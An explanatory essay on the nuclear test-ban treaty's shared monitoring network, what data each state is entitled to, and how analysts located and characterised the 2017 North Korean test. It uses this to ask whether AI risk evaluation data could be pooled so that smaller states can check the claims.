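# Equal access to nuclear test-ban monitoring data, and whether AI risk findings could be checked the same way

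## The test ban's shared monitoring data and the question it raises for AI

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its members watch for violations with a worldwide network of sensors, and every state that has signed can get the same data from that network, even if it has no nuclear weapons and few seismologists. The staff in Vienna who run the network leave each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

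The arrangement makes it easier for small states to check what large ones claim, which is often difficult. A great power may accuse a rival of breaking a treaty or vouch for the safety of its own technology, but it usually holds most of the evidence, and other states may lack the satellites, laboratories and specialists to check. In late 2025 President Donald Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The United States can look for proof with its own detection network, which dates from the middle of the last century. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant for the treaty's anniversary, presents Washington as relying more on that network than on the shared one. Most states have few such monitoring tools of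 their own, which arms-control specialists call national technical means and whose findings a state need not share.

For those states, the shared network is the main alternative to taking somebody's word. In *Less Testing Was a Choice. So Is the Future*, Robert Floyd (2026) wrote that the system "gives the world a way to check", though he heads the CTBTO, the treaty's organization in Vienna, and so has an interest in its reputation. Governments now face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies and countries hold most of the records behind claims about risk. The test ban is a natural precedent to consider.

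### The monitoring network

The treaty's network, the International Monitoring System (IMS), will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when complete. It combines four technologies, and CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System* describes each. The certification figures below come from CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). "Certified" means that a facility meets the organization's technical specifications.

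| Facility | What it picks up | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic stations | Shock waves through the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | The same, in support of the primary stations | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves through the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and gases in the air | 80 | 73 |
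| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactive substances in station samples | 16 | 14 |

That makes 307 certified facilities. A certified station may still not be working on a given day. All eleven hydroacoustic stations were certified at the end of 2025, but the one on Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean was waiting for a ship to repair its undersea cable. In July 2026, the CTBTO announced in *HA08 North repaired* that the network had full hydroacoustic coverage for the first time.

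Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations record waves, from which analysts can work out when and where something released energy, and roughly how much. The waves are weaker evidence of what released it. The network also picks up earthquakes, meteor strikes and large chemical explosions, including the one that devastated Beirut in 2020. Radionuclide stations help identify the source, since certain radioactive particles and gases can point to a nuclear one. But this evidence arrives later than the waves, if at all, because the material has to leak out of the ground or water and drift to a station. Analysts also have to distinguish it from the radioactive xenon that is always in the air, at levels that vary a great deal from place to place.

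A local institution operates each monitoring station under contract with the CTBTO. Equipment at the station digitally signs the data, and tamper detectors guard the enclosures, so the CTBTO can check whether the data it receives are authentic. These safeguards matter because many stations are in states that others might one day suspect of testing. Satellite, cellular, internet and land links carry the readings in near real time to the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which sends both raw and analysed data to the signatory states. The recipient is usually a national data centre, which a government designates to receive and analyse the data. Within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, according to the CTBTO (2026), all signatories receive its location, magnitude, time and depth, with any radionuclide findings to follow. In 2025 the system transmitted about 36 gigabytes a day.

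Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, put the smallest explosion the network can detect at about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 percent of the yield at Hiroshima. The record supports a figure of that order, at least for tests that nobody tried to hide. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. For the first test, the IDC had 22 detections and could place the explosion only within an area of 880 square kilometres. For the sixth, it had 189 detections, and the area shrank to 109 square kilometres. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) attributes the improvement partly to new stations and partly to the sixth test being much larger.

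The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but the network cannot reliably verify compliance below 500 tonnes. Its stations do register events in that range. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, an address to diplomats in Geneva, Floyd (2026) conceded that nobody can determine the origin of everything the stations register, "at least not with today's technology". The 2026 accusation against China concerns two such events, faint tremors in June 2020. Floyd (2026) said the network's data alone cannot determine their cause.

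### A treaty in operation but not in force

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and 71 states signed it on 24 September, the first day they could. Thirty years later it is still not binding law. It enters into force 180 days after all 44 states listed in its Annex 2 have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. These are the states that took part in the final negotiating session in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors listed by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

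Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed it. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. According to Kommersant, Russia did this to put itself on the same footing as the United States.

The test-ban treaty now has 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. Published counts differ, mostly because Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Pages from before then, such as *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* by NTI, an American non-profit, give 187 signatories and 178 ratifications.

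A second discrepancy concerns Russia. Kommersant counts Russia among the states that have ratified, which gives 36 of the 44 required states and leaves eight missing. The CTBTO leaves Russia out and counts 35, so nine are missing, and this is the right number for determining when the treaty becomes law. The CTBTO also leaves Russia out of its overall total, which makes Tonga the 179th state whose ratification still stands. That leaves nine of the 188 signatories without a standing ratification, but this is a different group of nine. It includes three states that are not among the 44 and excludes India, North Korea and Pakistan.

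Until the treaty enters into force, a Preparatory Commission in Vienna runs the monitoring system. The signatories set it up in November 1996, and it is usually called the CTBTO, although the actual organization will exist only once the treaty is in force. The Commission's job is to have the verification system ready on the treaty's first day, and the practical way to get a global sensor network ready is to switch it on. The system therefore already operates provisionally. Stations record data, the IDC processes it, and signatories receive it and pay for the service. The approved budget for 2025 is about $139 million.

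The signatories do not yet have the treaty's remedies. Until the treaty enters into force, no state can demand an on-site inspection or use the formal procedure for asking another state to explain a suspicious event. For now, the treaty has only signatories and no states parties, meaning states that it binds.

This halfway condition has held up better than one might expect. Of the 89 states that host facilities, 50 have signed an agreement with the Commission about them, and only 42 of those agreements are in force. Russia finished building its part of the network in December 2023, after revoking its ratification, and has 32 facilities in operation, second only to the United States. These two countries host the most equipment for detecting nuclear tests, and they have also threatened most publicly to resume testing. They may not always remain the largest hosts. Still, a government that wants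 to know what its rivals are doing has a reason to keep sharing data, whatever it thinks of the treaty.

### How governments came to share the data

The exchange of data began two decades before the treaty and grew out of a dispute over how far away an underground test could be detected. On 19 September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device, Rainier, beneath the Nevada desert. It was the first underground explosion to keep its radioactive products fully contained, which left seismic waves as the only evidence at a distance. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected the shot no farther than 400 kilometres away. After scientists who knew the subject protested, the figure rose to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska that also showed many other signals of about the same size in the same 24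 hours. The case for a test ban depended partly on this figure, which had come from the state doing the testing.

Experts from both blocs met in Geneva the following summer and considered a system of 160 to 170 land-based listening posts, which was never built. It could have identified 90 percent of earthquakes at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. The Soviets estimated 20 such cases a year and the Americans 100. The disagreement was serious because every case could mean foreign inspectors on Soviet territory.

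Experts met occasionally until 1973. After the last meeting, two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that such meetings would lead nowhere and that the work needed a standing body with a mandate. On 22 July 1976 the Geneva disarmament conference created one, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. Its first sessions drew specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies, as well as from Egypt, India, Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. The group's technical task was to specify a network of stations, the links between them, and the centres that would process their data.

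Much of its early work relied on a distinction between two kinds of data. Level I data were measurements that an analyst at the station had taken from the seismogram, such as the arrival time and amplitude of a wave. Level II data were mainly the waveforms themselves. Level I data were compact enough to send by telex in the 1970s, at 80 bits per second. Level II data were many orders of magnitude larger, and the original plan was to supply them only on request, for events of special interest. A recipient of Level I data can combine other people's readings but has to trust each one. An analyst in another country who has the waveform can take the reading again.

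Three trials followed. In 1984 participants exchanged Level I data over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication network. In 1991 they added waveforms, about 3 megabytes a day. Up to four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and the Washington area, analysed the results. By then, contributors to the group's work included Kenya, Indonesia and Zambia, according to a report to the Conference on Disarmament. The third trial began in January 1995 and replaced these centres with a single one, the prototype of today's IDC.

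By then diplomats were negotiating the treaty itself, in talks that ran from 1994 to 1996. Their mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the scientists' work into account and to set up a working group on verification. They already had a working data exchange. The plan for its third trial included 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, not far from the 50 and 120 in the final treaty. India told the Conference on Disarmament that it had joined the first two trials and would join the third, and that it wanted the new organization to be able to analyse the data as well as pass them on. Twenty years of technical cooperation had produced a system that states could use, but India still stayed out of the treaty.

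### The same question for AI

Evidence about the risks of the most capable AI systems, often called frontier systems, comes largely from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. An evaluator might, for example, give a system a hundred computer-hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The model works inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, and the same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another. Each run can leave a transcript, the full record of what the system received and did. The companies that build frontier systems produce most of this evidence, and a few government institutes and private groups, concentrated in the leading AI states, produce much of the rest. Other governments mostly see the conclusions, such as a score, a chart, or a statement that a risk is below some threshold. These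 conclusions are at best equivalent to what seismologists call Level I data.

The test ban gives some reason to think that a shared pool of AI assessment data could let a small state redo the analysis behind a claim about risk. Such a pool would hold the tasks, transcripts, settings and scores behind each claim. Under the test ban, rivals have supplied raw records to a common store for decades without agreeing on much else. The comparison is weakest in how the data are collected. Instruments in other countries can detect an underground explosion whether or not the tester cooperates, provided there are enough stations in enough places. An AI evaluation happens inside a computer and sends out no signal that a sensor abroad could pick up, so outsiders have a transcript only if the evaluator hands one over. The pool would therefore depend, far more than the IMS does, on the companies and states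 whose claims it was supposed to check.

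## What the treaty entitles each state to receive, and who decides what the data mean

A small state's claim to the monitoring data rests on Article IV of the treaty, which covers verification, and on Part I of its Protocol, which lists the services that the International Data Centre (IDC) owes to governments. Both appear in the official booklet, CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022). Besides getting copies of recordings, a government can ask how the centre reached its figures, supply its own software for the centre to run, or have the centre's experts re-examine an event. The annual contribution it already pays covers nearly all of this. It cannot, however, get a ruling from the CTBTO in Vienna that another country has tested a bomb.

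Strictly, these rights belong to states parties. For now, signatories receive the data as members of the Preparatory Commission, whose policy-making body includes them all (CTBTO, 2025). After entry into force, the data will go to states parties, according to *A New Look at the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. The treaty can enter into force without the three signatories that are not on the list of 44 and have no ratification in effect, and its wording would then give them no right to the data.

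### The right to the data

Paragraph 4 of Article IV gives all states parties, "irrespective of their technical and financial capabilities", an equal right of verification and an equal obligation to accept it. Paragraph 14 sets out the corresponding duties of the Technical Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff, which includes the IDC. Under 14(e), the staff must make "all data, both raw and processed" available to every state party, together with any reports they produce. Under 14(f), they must provide "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", and under 14(g) they must store all the data and reports. Paragraph 18 gives each state the right to take part in the data exchange and to see all the data that reach the IDC.

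The treaty defines none of the four adjectives and sets no deadline for "timely" access. The adjectives still rule out some obvious ways of favouring large contributors, such as sending them the data first or giving everyone else only a summary. Access to raw data may be the most valuable part of the entitlement, since it gives every state the waveforms for any event it chooses. The Geneva experts had first planned to provide waveforms only for events of special interest.

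Two less prominent provisions also help with checking. Paragraph 14(k) lets any state party request the techniques that the secretariat uses to compile, process and analyse the data. With these and the recordings, a state's analysts can repeat a calculation and, if they still disagree with the result, find the step they dispute. Paragraph 14(l) requires reports on how well the network and the IDC are performing, and paragraph 23 of the Protocol adds continuous reporting on the condition of stations and communications links. A government needs this information when it weighs the absence of a signal, because a station that was out of order could have missed an event.

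States are also entitled to data that the IDC itself has not used. Primary seismic stations send their recordings to Vienna continuously, while the 120 auxiliary stations send theirs when the IDC asks. Paragraph 20 of the Protocol gives states access, through the IDC, to the archives at both kinds of station. An analyst who thinks a particular auxiliary station was well placed to record an event can therefore ask for its recording, even if the IDC never requested it for its own bulletin.

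Under paragraph 9 of Article II, members divide the organization's costs according to the United Nations scale of assessments, so the richest states pay the most. Every member can select from the same standard range of products and services, however much it contributes, and paragraph 21 of Article IV requires the organization to cover the cost. A state pays separately only for data or products outside that range.

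### The services and what they cost

Paragraphs 18 to 22 of the Protocol set out the standard range.

| Service | Paragraph | Price to the state | Status of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event lists, bulletins and summaries | 18 | Free | IDC product, for all states parties |
| Special study of an event's measurements | 19 | Free | No separate rule |
| Regular forwarding of chosen data and products | 20(a) | Free | Open to all on the same terms |
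| Retrieval from the archives | 20(b) | Free | Open to all on the same terms |
| Expert help in identifying the source of an event | 20(c) | Free "for reasonable efforts" | Requesting state's product, but available to all |
| Screening by the state's own criteria | 21 | Free | Requesting state's product, with no stated duty to share |
| Running the state's own software | 22(b) | Free "for reasonable efforts" | Requesting state's product, with no stated duty to share |
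| Help in building up a national data centre | 22(c) | No price stated | Not applicable |

The standard products are the basis for everything else. Computers process the raw data, analysts review the results, and the IDC publishes lists of every signal it detected and bulletins of the events it could locate. The bulletins give the uncertainty of each calculated value. Executive summaries show what data came in and which parts of the system were working. A state interested in only one region can ask for extracts.

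Of these products, the screened event bulletin is where the centre comes closest to giving an opinion. In event screening, the centre applies numerical criteria to set aside events that look natural or non-nuclear, such as deep earthquakes. Some criteria are global, and others supplement them in regions where the global set fits poorly. The bulletin must also give a number for how far each event meets the criteria, so that readers can see whether it met them easily or only just.

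When the centre screens events, it can mark one as consistent with an earthquake or a mine blast, but it has no category for "nuclear explosion". An event stays on the list if the centre could not mark it as harmless, perhaps because it was too faint to measure well. Governments therefore misread the bulletin if they treat the remaining events as suspected nuclear explosions.

If the estimates for an event seem unreliable, a state can request a special study under paragraph 19. Experts then closely review the network's data to improve estimates such as the event's depth or magnitude. A single value can settle a case. For example, a reliable depth of about 50 kilometres rules out a test, because nobody can place a bomb that far underground.

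Paragraph 20 lets a state place a standing order and receive its selected data automatically, or search the IDC's database as needed. Both are free, but the treaty leaves "volumes and formats" to the IDC's Operational Manual. How much a state can download without charge therefore depends partly on a technical document that members can revise without amending the treaty.

Expert help under paragraph 20(c) goes further than any other service. At a state's request, the centre's specialists will analyse network data, along with other relevant data the state provides, to help it identify the source of a specific event. For instance, a government could send recordings from a university seismometer for specialists in Vienna to examine alongside the network's own. The work is free "for reasonable efforts", a phrase that the treaty does not define but that presumably protects a limited staff from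 unlimited requests. According to CTBTO, the secretariat had 340 people from 92 countries to run the whole system in July 2025, 227 of them at the professional level.

The centre's experts do the analysis, but the output counts as a product of the state that requested it, so the centre has not officially identified anything. The output must also be available to all states parties. Governments with few seismologists can therefore benefit from a question that another government asked, but no government can consult the experts privately. If it asks about a tremor beneath a powerful neighbour's territory, the neighbour can read the answer, so some governments may prefer not to ask.

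For a more private option, a state can use paragraph 21 to have the IDC apply the state's own screening criteria to any standard product, automatically and regularly. It might, for example, want stricter criteria for a region that worries it. Under paragraph 22(b), a state can also supply its own algorithms, which the IDC will install to calculate quantities not included in the IDC's manual. The results of both belong to the requesting state, and neither paragraph requires the state to share them.

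The treaty is more naturally read as letting a state keep the results of national screening and state-supplied software to itself, because the drafters attached an explicit sharing duty to expert help but not to either of these. It could also be argued that the results fall under paragraph 9 of Article IV, which makes information that the organization obtains through the verification regime available to all. But there is a good reason to let a state withhold them, since others could learn from its choice of criteria where it is looking and what it suspects.

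The last service, under paragraph 22(c), is help in developing the ability to receive, process and analyse the data at a national data centre. Paragraph 22(a) adds help in working out which data and screening a state needs. The Protocol gives no price for either, but both appear to fall under the general rule in Article IV that the organization pays for the standard range of services. The help under paragraph 22(c) could be worth more to a small state than all the other services, because it is the only one that reduces the need for them.

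### Where the centre's work stops

Paragraph 18 of the Protocol also provides that the IDC's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and that those judgements remain the responsibility of states parties. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), an American scientific review, explains that the organization detects and locates an event, while member states identify it. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) adds that states parties also determine whether anyone has broken the treaty. A government therefore has to decide what physically happened and then make the legal and political judgement of whether it was a violation. The staff in Vienna can give it technical help only with the first decision.

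Negotiators argued for more than a year over how far that help should go. Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009) gives the fullest account. Johnson campaigned for a test ban with Greenpeace before reporting on the talks from Geneva. She plainly sympathizes with the delegations that had few experts of their own, but her account still makes the arguments for each position easy to follow.

The United States wanted the IDC to do as little interpretation as possible. It was the only country that had run a prototype of such a centre, in Virginia. It proposed that the IDC process the data only far enough to list the events detected, then distribute and archive the result. The American delegation argued that doing more would usurp the responsibility of states to assess compliance. There are also practical reasons to leave that judgment to states. A centre that named violators would become a party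 to every dispute. The states it accused might be hosting its stations and funding part of its budget, and they could retaliate by withholding either. One mistaken verdict could also lose the centre the trust that makes its data useful to rival states.

The Group of 21, a caucus of non-aligned states at the Geneva conference, replied that most governments could not interpret so much data and would in practice have no say. Some of its members wanted the IDC itself to declare violations, but this attracted little support because most delegations accepted that assessing compliance takes political judgement. In its formal statement of June 1995, the group asked only that the centre analyse the data into comprehensible bulletins, highlight anomalous events and offer preliminary identifications with probabilities attached. The group argued that this would help states exercise their responsibility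 to judge compliance. Australia had already proposed in March that the centre's bulletins include automated preliminary identification.

In February 1996 Ralph Alewine, the American expert who coordinated the negotiations on the IDC, set out three options. Under the first, the centre would send out data with no standard screening, and each state would do its own filtering and analysis. Under the second, it would screen events by internationally agreed criteria and give some technical assistance to states that needed more. Under the third, it would also screen events to each state's own specifications, provide expert evaluation to help identify events, and help states set up analysis at their national data centres.

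Alewine presented the first option, which was closest to his own government's position, as the cheapest for the organization. Other negotiators pointed out that it would be the most expensive for any state that wanted to participate fully in decisions, because each would have to build the missing capacity at home. The disagreement was partly about who would pay for the analysis. If the centre does it once, members share the cost according to income, but if each state does its own, the poorest have to pay as much as the richest and most of them will go without analysis.

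In March 1996, Germany became the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly on this point. It argued that the three options differed in their degree of technical screening but not on any major principle, and that the centre should use its expertise to filter the data substantially. Germany said this would save money in the long run and let more states participate. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the final year of talks, then proposed what delegates called "enhanced option 2", which combined international screening criteria with filtering to each state's own criteria and some additional technical help. The United States and the other delegations accepted it in May.

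The outcome was less of a midpoint than the label implies. The treaty contains nearly everything on Alewine's third list: national screening in paragraph 21, expert help with identification in paragraph 20(c), and assistance to national data centres in paragraph 22(c). The United States prevailed on whose name the conclusions carry. The centre may do most of the analytical work that a small state needs, provided that the state asks for it and the conclusion goes out under the state's name.

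This compromise protects the centre better than it protects the states that rely on it. Because the centre's staff can never call an event a nuclear test, an accused government has to contradict only other governments, whose motives it can question. A small state must decide for itself whom to believe, with expert help if it requests it. But states would probably never have agreed to give the centre the power to find a state guilty of testing, and those that already feared spying and harassment under the treaty certainly would not have.

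### Confidentiality, suspension and unpaid dues

The treaty qualifies its promise of access to everything. Under Article II, the organization may request only the information it needs and must protect what it learns about civil and military activities. Paragraph 8 of Article IV repeats the duty of protection, and paragraph 9 makes the general right of access subject to that duty. Paragraph 7 gives each state the right to protect sensitive installations and to prevent the disclosure of confidential information unrelated to the treaty.

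These clauses probably matter most for inspections, where foreign inspectors might see something secret that is unrelated to testing. A seismogram reveals far less, but the clauses could still affect a state that wants to publish its findings. Paragraph 7 of Article II obliges each state to treat as confidential whatever it "receives in confidence" from the organization and to use it only in connection with its rights and duties under the treaty. Paragraph 14(e) of Article IV applies that rule to the use of monitoring data.

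The rule's scope is open to argument, because it applies only to information received in confidence, and paragraph 10 of Article IV protects the international exchange of data for scientific purposes. Whatever its scope, the rule does little to hinder a government that wants to persuade other governments, because they can look up the same recordings. Journalists and the public have no right to see them, so they may be harder to convince.

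The Conference of all states parties may also restrict or suspend a state's "rights and privileges" if that state has failed to correct a compliance problem within a set time (Article V, paragraph 2, reproduced in Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1997). The clause neither mentions nor excludes data, so a government under suspicion could lose access to the recordings that might clear it.

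The safeguards against misuse are reasonably strong. Each state has one vote in the Conference. On matters of substance, the Conference must first seek consensus, and if that fails, it can decide only by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. A great power therefore could not suspend a small critic without the support of many other states. The Conference also cannot expel a state party, because Article II forbids depriving it of membership.

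A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond the member's control. Article II does not withhold data for unpaid dues, so on the treaty's wording a member that has lost its vote can still receive the monitoring data but cannot vote on what the organization does about them.

### Evidence from outside the shared system

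Equal access covers only the data the organization holds, not what governments learn through their own monitoring systems, which the treaty calls national technical means. Paragraph 5 of Article IV allows every state party to use information from these systems, as long as this is consistent with international law and respect for sovereignty. Paragraph 6 forbids other states to interfere with them. A state may request an on-site inspection on this evidence alone. The National Research Council says the American systems can detect, locate, identify, characterize and attribute explosions, and that these capabilities are mostly secret. The United States can therefore use its own data as well as the shared data, which is all that a state without such systems has.

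China and Pakistan objected to this throughout the negotiations, and both said that false American intelligence had harmed them in the past. Sha Zukang, China's ambassador, called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective", and argued that allowing them would put most states parties in an extremely unequal position. Many members of the Group of 21 also did not want to legitimize a form of verification that only a few privileged states could use, against whomever they chose. According to Acronym, part of the difficulty was that delegations meant different things by the term. Some meant satellites and extra seismic stations, while others also included intercepted communications, informers and spies, which Russia wanted to exclude.

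China also proposed a remedy, an internationally funded system of satellites and electromagnetic-pulse sensors that would give all states a share of what only a few possessed. Peter Marshall, the British seismologist who coordinated the technical work on the monitoring network, calculated that 18 satellites would add $2.7 billion to the network's cost. China answered that putting sensors on 45 commercial satellites that Motorola planned to launch would cost about $50 million. Most delegations judged a dedicated system too expensive and expected the organization to get what it needed from national and commercial satellites. To avoid the expense, they accepted that the satellites' owners would decide what to show them.

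The United States replied that nobody should depend entirely on a multilateral system, and cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme had come to light only in 1991, as proof. It also argued, along with Russia and other European states, that secret capabilities deter cheating. A state planning a clandestine test can look up the positions of the treaty's stations, estimate its chance of escaping detection and design the explosion accordingly, but it can't do this for instruments it doesn't know about. The United States also had a domestic reason for making these arguments. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had indicated that they would not certify the treaty as verifiable unless they could use their own evidence, and the Senate was unlikely to ratify it without that certification.

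Several delegations proposed compromises. France suggested accepting both kinds of evidence but giving them different weight. South Africa wanted the organization to evaluate objectively any national data a state submitted. Israel proposed letting governments make data from their national facilities available to the IDC. The United States rejected such compromises and called the matter a treaty-breaker. Ramaker's final text allowed national evidence, subject to the condition about international law. According to Johnson, negotiators understood this phrase to exclude espionage, though her earlier report for Acronym attributes that understanding to the Russians in particular. The treaty does not define the phrase. To reassure the objectors, Ramaker stated for the record that verification would rely on objective information and respect the sovereignty of states.

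Paragraphs 27 and 28 of Article IV keep a small part of the Israeli idea. A state may offer data from national stations outside the treaty's network if it pays for the secretariat to certify those stations. The IDC can then use the data when a state party asks for help clarifying a suspicious event. The scheme is voluntary and designed for stations that meet the network's technical standards, so it does little to make secret intelligence available.

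The argument from deterrence is good but incomplete. Small states are safer if a would-be tester cannot be sure of hiding a test, but that does not help them check an accusation that rests on secret evidence. Acronym offers some reassurance. Approving an inspection takes 30 votes in the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, and members are likely to find evidence from the shared network more persuasive than evidence they cannot examine. An accuser would therefore have a reason to build its case on data that everyone holds. Until the treaty enters into force, however, there is no council, and a government can make its accusation in a speech without releasing any evidence.

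## How a national data centre turns the shared data into its own finding

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, an explosion shook Mount Mantap in north-eastern North Korea, the site of the country's five earlier nuclear tests. North Korea announced that it had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. Other governments had to check whether the explosion was nuclear and whether the bomb used fusion, which allows far larger yields than fission alone. The shared recordings gave their national data centres strong evidence that the explosion was nuclear but very little about whether the bomb used fusion.

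### From the first signal to the analysts' bulletin

Seismic waves from North Korea's nuclear test took 11 minutes to reach Norway, 7,360 kilometres away, according to *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* (2017) by NORSAR, a seismological institute that serves as Norway's national data centre. Governments could get the recordings immediately, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017), so they could start their own analysis without waiting for Vienna's.

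The digital signatures on the data are one protection against tampering. *Putting the CTBT into practice* mentions another, the overlap between the areas that many stations cover. To hide this explosion, someone would have had to tamper with more than a hundred stations.

Computers at the IDC first search each station's recording for disturbances and measure when each one arrived, how large it was and which direction it came from. They then work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, which is hard because there are typically more than 100 earthquakes a day. The IDC issues the results as three automatic lists, at the times given in CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, and its analysts then correct the third.

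| Product | When it is ready | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw recordings | As they arrive | Whatever the stations send |
| Standard Event List 1 | Within 1 hour | Primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | Within 4 hours | Also auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound |
| Standard Event List 3 | Within 6 hours | Also data that arrived late |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | 2 days after the 2017 test | Analysts' corrections to the third list |
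| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | After the reviewed bulletin | Reviewed events that screening did not set aside |

Published timings differ somewhat. *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics*, by Graham and Le Bras, gives an hour and a half for the first list. In April 2008, CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre* gave two, six and twelve hours for the three lists, so the service has become faster since then. It also gave four to six days for the reviewed bulletin. The two days of September 2017 may not be typical, because the UN Security Council was already discussing the test and the IDC had good reason to hurry.

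The automatic lists contain many mistakes, so a government that relies on them may react to an event that never happened or overlook a real one. The software sometimes merges two events or splits one into two. IDC analysts check every entry on the third list, and their review roughly halves the number of events that qualify for further attention. They also add events that the software missed. According to *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (2023), about 20 percent of the events in the analysts' working bulletin were not on the third automatic list.

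For an explosion as large as the 2017 test, the first results were quite good. The initial detection used 36 seismic stations and gave a magnitude of 5.8. The reviewed bulletin drew on 131 seismic stations, two hydroacoustic stations and one infrasound station. Further analysis raised the magnitude to 6.1, an increase of 0.3 that multiplies the estimated explosive yield by about two and a half.

### Locating the event

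An analyst locates an event from the times at which its waves reached different stations. There are four unknowns: latitude, longitude, depth and the moment the event began. The software starts with a guess at all four and uses a model of the Earth's interior to predict when the wave should have reached each station. For every station it then calculates:

residual = observed arrival time − (guessed start time + predicted travel time)

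It adjusts the guess until the sum of the squared residuals is as small as possible. Four arrivals are enough to get an answer, but with only four the fit will usually look perfect even if one reading is wrong. Analysts need more stations to catch these errors.

Suppose eight stations form an even ring around a shallow event whose depth the analyst already knows. The waves travel at 8 kilometres a second, and a clock error makes one station record the arrival four seconds late. The best fit then places the event 8 kilometres too far from that station and half a second too late. The faulty reading is still 2.5 seconds later than the fit predicts, while the others are off by at most about 1.2 seconds. Leaving out the faulty station moves the location back by 8 kilometres, and the other seven readings agree exactly. Leaving out a good station instead moves the location by less than 4 kilometres,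 and the remaining readings still conflict.

Readings never agree exactly, because no model of the Earth's interior is perfect. A station may consistently record waves from one region late because they pass through slow rock. Before discarding a suspicious reading, an analyst therefore compares it with the same station's record of earlier events in the area.

A station that recorded nothing can also help show whether a listed event is real. Kvaerna (2011) worked on checking entries on the automatic lists against each station's known ability to detect events from a given region. If several stations sensitive enough to record an event did not record it, the computer may have combined unrelated signals.

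In 2017, the IDC had plenty of stations, but few were close to the explosion. Scientists at Germany's national data centre, which is part of the country's geological institute, BGR, worked with others on a detailed analysis of the test, *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test* (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019). They attribute the remaining uncertainty in the IDC's location to the fact that only eight network stations were within 2,100 kilometres. Adding 25 regional stations from outside the network did not help much, because even the nearest was 372 kilometres away.

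The scientists got a better location by comparing each station's recording of the 2017 test with its recordings of the earlier ones. Waves from the same mountain to the same station pass through nearly the same rock, so errors in the Earth model largely cancel out. The remaining timing differences show how far apart the explosions were, here with an error of less than 100 metres. To convert these distances into map coordinates, the scientists needed the position of one test, so they fixed the January 2016 test at the point where satellite radar had shown that the ground deformed most.

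The German location is about 4 kilometres from the IDC's and within its margin of error. Italy's seismological institute, INGV, published another location within seven hours of the explosion, in *A magnitude M 6.3 (nuclear explosion) earthquake occured in region* (2017). That location is about 7 kilometres south of the German one. The three are close enough together to leave no doubt which country the explosion took place in.

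### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect 65 to 70 percent of the events in the reviewed bulletin to remain after event screening. Qorbani counts 760,000 reviewed events over 25 years, or about 83 a day. At that average rate, screening would leave more than fifty events a day. A national data centre therefore still has to do much of the sorting itself, usually by looking at the same characteristics in more detail.

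A deep source is the clearest sign that an event was an earthquake, but depth is hard to measure from distant stations. Waves from a deeper source reach all of them slightly earlier, much as they would if the event had begun earlier. So analysts look for an echo, a wave that travels up from the source, bounces off the surface and arrives after the direct wave. The delay between the two waves depends on the depth.

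For the 2017 test, the delay was a fraction of a second. Gaebler and colleagues combined the signals within each of four groups of sensors in North America to make the echo clearer, and found a depth of 400 to 800 metres. That depth is consistent with a bomb in a tunnel, but it does not rule out an earthquake, since some earthquakes are also shallow.

A second test compares two kinds of body waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. P waves compress and stretch the rock, while the slower S waves shake it sideways. An explosion pushes outward in all directions and mainly produces P waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces strong S waves. The CTBTO illustrates the difference with a South Korean station's recordings of North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and a 2002 earthquake in the same region. The explosion produced large P waves followed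 by much smaller S waves, while the earthquake produced small P waves followed by much larger S waves.

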